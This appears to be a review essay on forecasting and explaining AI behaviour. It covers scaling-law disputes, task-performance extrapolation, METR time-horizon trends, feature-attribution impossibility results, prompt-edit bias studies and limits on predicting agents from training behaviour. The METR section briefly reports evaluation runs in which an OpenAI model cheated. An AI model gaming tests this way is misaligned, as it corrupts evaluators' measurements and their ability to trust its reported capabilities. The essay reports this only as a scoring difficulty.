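Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained much of the conflict. Kaplan's team had lowered the rate on the same long schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result. (Their target was 0.88, the figure before Kaplan's team adjusted for batch size and arrived at 0.73.) Then they changed the procedure step by step, on two collections of web text:

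| Procedure | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counting the output layer's computation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The schedule that Hoffmann's team had blamed made little difference. The output layer mattered because leaving it out understates the computation by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, more than the best total amount of training data for many small ones. Those models needed extra data to finish the warm-up. The data therefore hardly had to grow at larger budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow very fast. The batch size,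 the amount of text the model processes before each update, was also the same throughout, and small models got only a few hundred updates.

Kaplan's team kept the warm-up and batch size equal across models, as a comparative clause seems to require. But the same warm-up is brief for a large model and takes up all of a small model's training. Getting Hoffmann's exponent requires settings that are right for each model's size, which is closer to Schurz's "all others being right" than to "all others being equal". The right settings are hard to know for a model nobody has trained. Porian and colleagues used small models to fit further power laws for the best batch size and learning rate, so their scaling law depends on these other laws.

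Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's N left out the embeddings. If n is the number of other parameters, Pearce and Song found that the total in Hoffmann's models was about

N = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3).

In a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters, the embeddings make up 83% of the total. They make up half at about 10 million and less than 5% at a billion. Pearce and Song put this relationship into Hoffmann's formula, simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range and counted only the non-embedding parameters. The resulting exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

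In terms of n, the true relation in this range is a curve on a log-log plot rather than the straight line of a power law, but a straight line fits part of it well. Kaplan's exponent was therefore a fair summary of small models counted in his way, and the mistake was to extend it from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion and beyond. Checking the quality of the fit would not have revealed the problem. In Porian's reproduction, the fit that led to the wrong exponent had an R² of at least 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit.

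Errors in the parameter count do not always distort the results this much. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately altered the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data and found that sizeable changes left the main results intact. The results were most sensitive to additive and systematic errors. Omitting the embeddings is roughly an error of this kind, because it removes a large share of a small model's parameters but almost none of a large model's.

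### How far forecasts of loss have held

The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues cannot all hold indefinitely. If training follows their schedule for using compute efficiently, data grow so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below what their law for limited data allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that the laws must fail at or before that point. They thought it was many orders of magnitude away. About two years later, Gopher used roughly 6,700 petaflop-days, which is within the estimated range.

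Short extrapolations of the loss work when the models are well tuned. Porian and colleagues trained one model with about three times the largest budget in their fit, and its loss of 2.943 was on the predicted trend. The same kind of curve, when fitted to their badly tuned experiments, extrapolated poorly.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning an accurate scaling law requires. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of settings and kept the best. Trying 4 combinations produced no visible law, 64 produced a rough one, and 256 produced an accurate one. Small models need the most tuning, because only about 8% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. The method of counting parameters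 mattered less, and all six that they tried gave a reasonable law. They still advise against relying on the extrapolated number, because small errors compound. They prefer to use small models to find out which of two designs improves more with size.

Extrapolation also depends on which combinations of size and data the developers have tried. Suppose every run used 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann's results suggest. Then D = 20N, and the formula becomes

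L = E + A/N^α + B/(20N)^β.

If every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters and α equals β, the last two terms merge into one, and no number of runs can separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. The law may then fit every run and still fail for a model with a different ratio, such as 200 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, after fitting to runs with a single ratio, Hoffmann's formula had an average R² of 0.78 at other ratios and Kaplan's had 0.50.

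Developers now deliberately depart from the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this ratio minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. A company that expects many users would often rather train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Scaling laws whose best experimental support comes from the old ratio may not apply to these models.

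If one scaling formula is more accurate than another inside the fitted range, that is only weak evidence that it will be more accurate outside it. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a new one on the same set of training runs. The new formula had about half the error inside the fitted range (0.41 against 0.77), but only slightly less far outside it (2.32 against 2.46). When the researchers fitted both formulas to an L-shaped selection of the runs, the new one was also much more accurate far from the data (1.57 against 9.82).

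### From loss to performance on tasks

Customers want to know whether a language model can answer questions or write a program, and a smooth fall in loss doesn't settle that. Suppose a task needs 20 correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, so that it succeeds with probability p²⁰. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99, the success rate rises from 1% to 12% to 82%. Someone who tested only the weaker models might wrongly conclude that the stronger ones would fail too.

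Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often task performance follows a predictable curve. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether performance y fitted

y = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where x measures the model's error on a chosen sample of text, and a, b and c are constants for the task. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28 it got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

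The researchers classified the curves after seeing all the results, but a developer has to decide whether a curve is regular before training the large model. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed. It also comes from one project's tasks and models.

Even the regular curves depended on the setup. For one reading task, which of two training datasets looked better changed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text. They also compared their results on ten tasks with those of a second project. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in their results but followed a clean curve in the second project's. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another task, the second project showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, a gap in the evidence that better experiments could fill.

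Some researchers blame the usual method, which first predicts an intermediate quantity, such as the loss, and then predicts task accuracy from that. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training computation, with an extension for different ratios of tokens to parameters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) keeps an intermediate quantity but looks for a better one than loss. It tests this approach by using the first 80,000 training steps to forecast accuracy after 1.4 million, which is about 18 times as much computation.

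Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a narrower regularity found by other researchers. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. A developer can use this to choose between two designs without being able to predict what either will do. The regularity may also have exceptions, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance* cites evidence that models with identical loss can differ substantially on tasks.

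For a product, the ceteris-paribus clause also has to cover everything that happens after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that further training on instructions and human preferences can greatly change performance without changing the computation used in the main run. A forecast based on that computation alone would miss the change.

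### Why the laws might hold

Kaplan and colleagues compared their neural scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which engineers can use without tracking individual molecules. Physicists have a theory that explains the gas law and shows when it will fail, for example at high pressure. Scaling laws have no accepted theory of this kind, but there are several candidates.

One explanation is that the laws come mainly from the data. Text contains a few patterns that matter a great deal and a very long tail of patterns that matter less and less. Suppose the k-th most important pattern reduces the loss by k^−(1+s), and a network learns the patterns in order of importance. After it has learned n of them, the loss still to be removed is about

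n^−s / s,

which is a power law in n. If a network with twice the parameters learns twice as many patterns, the loss is a power law in size too. On this view, any sufficiently flexible architecture should show a power law on natural text, though the exact constants also depend on the architecture. The law should stop once a network has learned everything in a fixed dataset, and it should change when developers switch to data with a different tail, such as computer code or text written by other models.

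The reading list *Simple Macroscopic Empirical Laws* includes several other proposed explanations of scaling laws. *Scaling laws from the data manifold dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) treats the data as points on a surface with d dimensions, which a larger network can divide into finer pieces. The scaling exponent is then about 4/d, so a forecast should fail when new data have a different d. *The quantization model of neural scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) supposes that networks learn separate skills, starting with those most often useful. Each skill may appear suddenly while the loss averaged over thousands of them falls smoothly. This would explain why loss is easier to predict than performance on a task, and it implies that forecasters should expect surprises on any task that depends on a single rare skill.

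Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition yields robust neural scaling*, attribute the scaling law to interference inside the network. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and widening the network reduces the interference. If so, the law should depend less on the details of the data, and it should end when the network is wide enough to give every feature its own dimension.

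These explanations all fit the training runs that researchers have already done, so those runs haven't settled which one is right. They make different predictions for unusual data and very wide networks. Until one of them has passed tests under those conditions, a forecaster has little basis for applying a scaling law to a new setting. Nguyen (2026) draws the same contrast with physics in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*: the gravity that acts on the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in orbit, but regularities in deep learning typically support predictions only in closely related settings.

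### Laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished laws from trends. A law is universal and conditional, meaning that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend is only a rise or fall observed at a particular place and time. Popper warned that a trend in population growth might last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. We can still use a trend to make predictions if we find the conditions that produce it and have reason to expect them to last. For example, Popper granted that the means of production might tend to accumulate, but he did not expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. In his view, people who mistake trends for laws fail to imagine that the conditions could change.

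By this standard, Hoffmann's formula has the form of a law, though one with a narrow range, while "AI models improve every year" describes a trend. The formula gives a loss for any N and D, regardless of the year, and researchers can test it by choosing N and D themselves.

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gave roughly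 four months.

All these figures describe steady exponential growth, but they lead to very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Four months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |

More careful curve-fitting can't determine which row to use, because the date does not cause the improvement. The horizon grows because developers add computation, collect data and find better training methods, and the doubling time presumably changed because they began doing these things faster or differently. A forecaster who wants to do more than extend a trend has to predict those activities and know how the horizon responds to them. Scaling laws describe at best part of that response, since they relate computation to loss and only unreliably to performance on tasks.

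The trend also depends on how METR scores its tests. METR's June 2026 values for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, range from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scores runs in which the model cheated. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of the trend at one doubling every four months. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours, including the upper end of this range, unreliable with its current tasks.

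## What does changing one input at a time show about a model?

Scaling laws are mostly for forecasting models that developers have yet to train. Once a model exists, people often ask narrower questions about it, such as whether it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned more. They can answer this one by changing the income on the form and running the model again. An analyst with a copy of the model can hold every other input fixed, whereas nobody can repeat a car journey with only the driver's blood alcohol changed. The analyst therefore meets the comparative clause exactly, at least for the inputs.

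### Ceteris-paribus profiles

Biecek and Burzykowski, in *Ceteris Paribus Profiles*, describe a graph of such changes. The analyst fixes one case, varies one input and plots the output:

h(z) = f(x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, z, xⱼ₊₁, …, xₚ)

Here f is the model, x₁ to xₚ are the inputs for the chosen case, and z runs through the values that input j typically takes.

The online version of the chapter, *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, applies this to a model that estimates people's chances of surviving the sinking of the Titanic. Henry is a 47-year-old man who boarded at Cherbourg and paid a fare of 25 to travel first class. The model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Changing only Henry's class has these effects:

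| Class entered for Henry | Estimated chance of survival |
|---|---|
| First (his actual class) | 24.6% |
| Second | 5.4% |
| Third | 10.0% |
| Deck crew | 45.4% |
| Engineering crew | 9.6% |
| Restaurant staff | 9.2% |

Anyone who runs the same model on these inputs will get these numbers, but they don't show that Henry would have been safer as a deckhand. The fourth row describes a sailor who bought a ticket, and the training data probably contained few or no such people. A higher fare lowers Henry's estimated chance of survival in the random forest but slightly raises it in a logistic regression model of the same data.

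The chapter warns that a profile describes the model, not causes in the world. Suppose a model predicts how long lung-cancer patients will survive. Its profile for a treatment shows how the prediction changes when someone edits the treatment on a patient's record. Doctors need a causal model to find out how changing the treatment itself would affect the patient's survival.

A model can depend strongly on an input that is unrelated to the quantity it predicts. Suppose a cook weighs flour in a bowl. If x₁ is the reading on the scales and x₂ is the weight of the empty bowl, then f = x₁ − x₂ is the weight of the flour. A heavier bowl raises the reading but doesn't change the amount of flour. The profile in x₂ holds the reading fixed, so it has a slope of −1, which could suggest that heavier bowls hold less flour. Statisticians call an input like the bowl's weight a suppressor variable. According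 to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, many popular explanation methods attribute importance to suppressors even when the suppressors have no statistical association with the target.

### Other cases and impossible cases

A profile for one case may also fail to describe others. In the model f = x₁ × x₂, the profile in x₁ is flat when x₂ = 0 and has a slope of 1 when x₂ = 1. Someone who plotted only the flat profile might conclude that x₁ doesn't matter. Analysts can look for such interactions by varying two inputs together, but a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs to check.

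Another option is to average the profiles. *Partial-dependence Profiles* defines a partial-dependence profile as the mean of the ceteris-paribus profiles for all cases in a dataset. If x₂ is 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, the average profile for x₁ in the model x₁ × x₂ has a slope of 0.5, which is wrong for every case. If x₂ is −1 in half the cases and 1 in the rest, the average is flat even though x₁ affects the output in every case. Like the average effect in a randomised experiment, the result depends on the mixture of cases. *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus*, a tutorial on these methods, warns that in complex models an individual profile may differ from the average, especially for unusual cases.

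Correlated inputs cause a different problem. The floor area of a flat and its number of rooms usually rise together, so a profile that varies only the number of rooms will soon describe a tiny flat with a dozen rooms. Two invented models show how much this can matter:

f = x₁

g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

Let x₁ and x₂ be the readings of two thermometers that hang side by side and always agree. When both read 20, the models f and g both give 20, and no test on real readings can distinguish the two models. But if an analyst raises x₁ to 21 and leaves x₂ at 20, f gives 21 and g gives 31, so their profiles in x₁ have slopes of 1 and 11.

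The slope of 11 is a poor predictor of what g will do in a warmer room, because both readings will rise and g will go up by only one degree for each degree of warming. The slope gives the right prediction if the first thermometer sticks at 21 while the room stays at 20. So to predict from a profile, a forecaster also has to know how the inputs will change together in use, which the profile doesn't show.

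### The smallest change that alters a decision

A bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with an income of £21,000 is giving a counterfactual explanation. In the strict version, which Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call a strong counterfactual, the explanation is the smallest change to the case that alters the decision. If only one input may change, an analyst can find it by following each profile outwards from the case until the decision flips, and picking the shortest distance. (This requires a common scale, since she has to compare pounds of income with, say, years of employment.)

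A strong counterfactual lets us predict that no smaller change to the inputs, in any combination, will alter the decision. In practice, programs usually just search for a nearby case with a different outcome, so an applicant who is told that an income of £21,000 would have been enough can't rule out that £20,500 would have been too. She also can't be sure that £22,000 would succeed unless she knows that the model never penalises a higher income.

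### What a feature attribution can hide

Instead of plotting a curve for every input, many analysts ask for a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to one particular output. Two common methods are SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, and integrated gradients. Both compare the case with a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. They share two properties:

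- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

People often treat the scores as predictions of what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. The paper proves that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing.

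A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Let f(x) = x² − x, let the case be x = 1, and let the baseline be −0.8 and 0.8 with equal probability. The output is 0 for the case and 1.44 and −0.16 for the baseline values, which average 0.64. By completeness, the score for x must be 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. Yet raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11, so the negative score does not mean that a higher x lowers the output.

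Suppose another model is identical near x = 1 but gives −1.84 instead of 1.44 at x = −0.8. The baseline average becomes −1 and the score changes sign to +1, even though the two models respond the same way to any small change in the case.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It assumes that the input in question can vary on both sides of its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, the class contains a model that has both.

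Suppose a user has some rule for inferring from the score whether raising the input raises or lowers the output. Let p be the rule's lowest probability of being right for any model in which the output rises, and q its lowest probability for any model in which it falls. The theorem implies that

p + q ≤ 1,

and tossing a coin already achieves p + q = 1.

This is a worst-case result, and training might produce only models for which the scores work, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They prove that, with a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each case and varied one input by up to 10% of its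 range, which amounts to plotting a short ceteris-paribus profile. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output responds to an input at all. She tries n random values within a distance δ of the present one. If the output does respond somewhere in that range by at least ε, and the model's slope never exceeds L, she will detect this with probability

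1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs for ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

### How simple does the model have to be?

The theorem doesn't cover every model. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that most attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of linear models. For tiny changes, the slope is also reliable in any smooth model. Much of the later work studies cases between these easy ones and arbitrary networks.

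Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knew. If she knows that the model is linear, its output and slopes at one point determine it. If the model might also have tiny, steep wiggles, the slope at a point may reflect only a wiggle. They prove that slopes and counterfactuals are uninformative if she knows only that the function is differentiable, and that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general. SHAP becomes informative if she knows that the tree is shallow, and counterfactuals do if she knows a limit on how steeply the output can change. They suggest that developers disclose such limits, or supply explanations that hold throughout a region. Profiles also depend on an assumption about smoothness, which is needed to justify drawing a line between the 101 points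 that the software accompanying Biecek and Burzykowski's chapter computes by default.

Simplicity alone may not be enough when inputs are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that no complete ranking of correlated inputs can be both faithful to the model and stable. The two thermometers show why one might expect this, since one training run could produce a model that uses only x₁ and the next could produce an equally accurate model that uses only x₂. In the experiments on real data in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), 35.4% of pairs of models agreed in their predictions but had substantially different attributions.

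Other researchers want to repair the scores. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* redefines SHAP to avoid known cases where it misleads people about which inputs matter more. A blog post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, accepts many of the criticisms as a guide for research but argues against "explainability perfectionism" in practice. This seems right for exploratory work. An analyst with 500 inputs can use attributions to choose ten to vary directly. She shouldn't rely on the scores to predict what will happen when an input changes, because she can change the input and run the model.

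### Editing one part of a prompt

Researchers study language models in the same way, changing one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's sex, and comparing the answers. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) likens this to finding out which switch controls which light in an unfamiliar room by flipping one switch at a time. That works in the room because people usually have sound intuitions about which other circumstances could matter. Those intuitions are much less reliable for language models, which often react to differences in wording that a reader would ignore.

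In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions, each about a particular patient, to the model DeepSeek-R1. When they swapped the patient's gender, the model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The first result on its own is therefore weak evidence that gender affects the model's diagnoses.

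The 14.9% is still a sound basis for predicting how often this swap will change an answer on similar questions, but it doesn't support the explanation that the answers changed because of the patient's gender. Yang and colleagues point out that every edit to a text is a compound treatment, which changes the wording as well as the fact it expresses. A prompt can convey that a patient is a woman by stating it outright, through pronouns or through a name. These versions may affect the model differently, so "the effect of gender, other things equal" is not one well-defined quantity.

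They compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because larger paraphrases change a model's output more often. A small model changed its advice on whether patients could manage at home 6% of the time when 5% of the tokens were altered, and 14% of the time when 60% were. They then repeated an earlier study that had found two Llama models to be sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only five of 120 statistical tests showed an effect larger than that of the matched paraphrases. All five were in the smaller model and involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations.

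Some effects remain after the comparison. When the researchers asked the models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. They also found a real bias when models had to decide whether a biography was of a professor or a nurse. In Qwen3-32B, changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a 50% probability to about 38%. The model was usually confident enough that this shift rarely changed its answer, so counting changed answers would have made the bias look negligible.

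The 115 negative tests also do not prove that gender and style had no effect. The study used only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning, which would make the comparison too strict.

In other studies, researchers change two inputs at once when they could vary them separately. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study of cultural differences in which the researchers wrote prompts in Chinese for simulated Chinese participants and in English for simulated Americans. Any difference between the groups could have come from the language or the stated nationality. Testing all four combinations of language and nationality would separate their effects.

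The problem is harder to see when only one number changes. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the usual price. When they asked the model to fill in details missing from the prompt, a higher stated price led it to give a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible, since prices in a shop tend to go together, but they mean that changing the price also changed the situation the prompt described, even though the rest of the text stayed the same. The simulated shoppers bought most at middling prices, while about 1,000 real people who answered a similar survey bought less as the price rose.

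Stating the missing facts can help, but it can also distort the results. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of the competing product in a test with Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Mentioning the competitor's price had made it matter far more to them than it does to most real shoppers. In another test, adding personal details about the shoppers reduced the error up to a point and then increased it.

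Gui and Toubia propose removing an ambiguity in the question. "The price is $8" could mean that the price happens to be $8, in which case other prices are probably high too, or that an experimenter has set it to $8, in which case they need not be. These questions have different answers, so no model can get both right from the same prompt. When the researchers stated that the price had been drawn at random, GPT-4o-mini's average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Predictions also improved by between 1% and more than 60% in every other model they tested, up to GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini's error was still far too large for setting prices. Training it on some of the survey answers, again with the random prices explained, reduced the error to 0.113 for kinds of product left out of the training.

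## How much does observed behaviour settle about new conditions?

An analyst can see how a model responds to a different price by editing the prompt and running the model again. She can't do this for a condition that she can't reproduce or that would be dangerous to try. For example, before any patient has taken a new drug, a hospital may want to know which treatments its AI system will recommend for patients who take it. The hospital has only records of the system's past recommendations and how the patients did. These records settle the question only if every decision rule that fits them gives the same recommendation in the new condition.

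### Predicting from beliefs and goals

People often predict one another in new situations by attributing beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which a forecaster predicts a system from its physical make-up, and the design stance, in which she predicts it from what its designers built it to do. A forecaster who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still expect it to take an undefended queen.

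In *True Believers*, Dennett described two opposing views of what it means to attribute a belief to someone. Realists think that asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether she has a certain virus, which is an objective fact about what is inside her. Interpretationists think it is more like asking whether she has style or talent. A forecaster does not need to decide between these views, since she only needs the attributed beliefs to predict behaviour well.

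Someone predicting an agent has to choose between beliefs that fit the same behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that low temperatures cause food scarcity. This description helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes. But a bear that acted as if short days caused the scarcity would do the same in every ordinary winter, and the two would behave differently in a warm one. The paper works out how far this ambiguity limits prediction.

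### An agent with an internal model

The mathematics uses structural causal models. Each model has a list of variables, a rule for calculating each variable from some of the others and from unobserved factors, and a probability distribution for the unobserved factors. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

Bellot and colleagues use one structural causal model for the real environment and another for the agent's picture of it. The second represents how the agent decides, without any claim about how it works inside. They make two main assumptions:

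- The agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility according to its internal model. Utility lies between 0 and 1.
- The agent is grounded in its training environment, which means that for every decision its internal model gives all the variables the same probabilities as the real environment does.

An agent could satisfy the second assumption by trying every option often enough in training to learn what each one leads to. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) gives some support for assuming that an agent has an internal model at all, by proving that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

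The assumptions about the observer are generous too. She knows the exact probabilities of everything that follows each decision in training, as if she had unlimited data, and she can see the utility the agent pursues, but not its internal model.

An observer can exclude a decision in a new condition if some alternative has higher expected utility in every internal model of the agent that fits the records. The agent is weakly predictable in that condition if the observer can exclude at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can exclude all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the excluded decisions are the dangerous ones.

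### The medical example

A medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The patient's blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1, and the utility, Y, is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Unobserved factors such as fitness divide the patients into five equally common types:

| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Y under treatment 0 | Y under treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
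| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI recommends treatment 1. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. Types 1 and 4 had that blood pressure anyway, and their outcomes stay the same. Nobody has seen what happens to types 2, 3 and 5 at a blood pressure of 1, so the internal model could contain various rules for them. Bellot and colleagues give two models that both reproduce the first table exactly but disagree about these three types:

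| Type of patient, with Z fixed at 1 | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI will go on recommending treatment 1 if it has model A, but will switch to treatment 0 if it has model B. The hospital could not work out which model the AI has from any amount of extra data from the original patients, because both models give those data the same probabilities.

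The records do narrow the possibilities a little. The preference gap between two treatments is the difference between their expected utilities in the agent's model. With blood pressure fixed at 1, types 1 and 4 contribute 0.4 to the expected utility of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. The other 60% of patients could contribute anything from 0 to 0.6 to either. Treatment 1 therefore has an expected utility between 0.4 and 1, and treatment 0 has one between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest possible gaps are:

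- treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
- treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

The observer could exclude treatment 0 only if the first bound were above zero, which would mean that treatment 1 was better even in the worst case. Likewise, she could exclude treatment 1 only if the second bound were above zero. Both bounds are negative, so she can exclude neither treatment. Without any records, each bound would have been −1.

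### When the observer can exclude a decision

The first theorem generalises this calculation. Let the new condition fix some variables at the values z, and let c be whatever the agent sees before it decides. Write E_a for the average utility that followed decision a in training among cases with both c and z, and P_a for probabilities in training under decision a. The observer can exclude decision b if and only if some alternative a satisfies

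E_a × P_a(c, z) / [P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)] − [E_b × P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)] / [P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)] > 0.

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility a could have in the agent's model, and the second is the highest b could have. In the medical example, the agent sees nothing about the patient before choosing, so both denominators are 1. Among patients whose blood pressure was already 1, treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half. The left-hand side is 1 × 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = −0.4, as before.

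A simpler version shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose the decision doesn't affect z, as treatment doesn't affect blood pressure here. Let p be the share of training cases in which z held anyway, and let g be the advantage of a over b in those cases. If the agent sees nothing first, the observer can exclude b only if

g × p > 1 − p.

Behaviour in training can exclude decisions in a "new" condition z only if z already held in more than half of the training cases, because the advantage g can't exceed 1. In the example, g is 0.5, so p, the share of training cases in which z held, has to be more than two-thirds, but it was only 0.4. Predictions about a particular kind of patient require a larger share. If that kind makes up 10% of cases, z must have held in more than 90% of all training cases.

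This limit applies to an agent that has learned from one environment. The second theorem covers agents that have learned from several, including some where experimenters had already fixed part of what the new condition will fix. Adding environments can tighten the bounds and never loosens them. As an invented example, suppose the new condition fixes both blood pressure and diet, and that 70% of patients already have the required blood pressure and 70%, independently, already eat the required diet. Only 49% then meet both requirements, so the observer can't exclude any treatment from the ordinary records. But if the agent has also learned from a ward where everyone eats the required diet, 70% of the patients there meet both. The observer can then exclude a treatment if, among the ward's patients with the required blood pressure, its recovery rate is more than about 43 percentage points below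 the alternative's (0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43).

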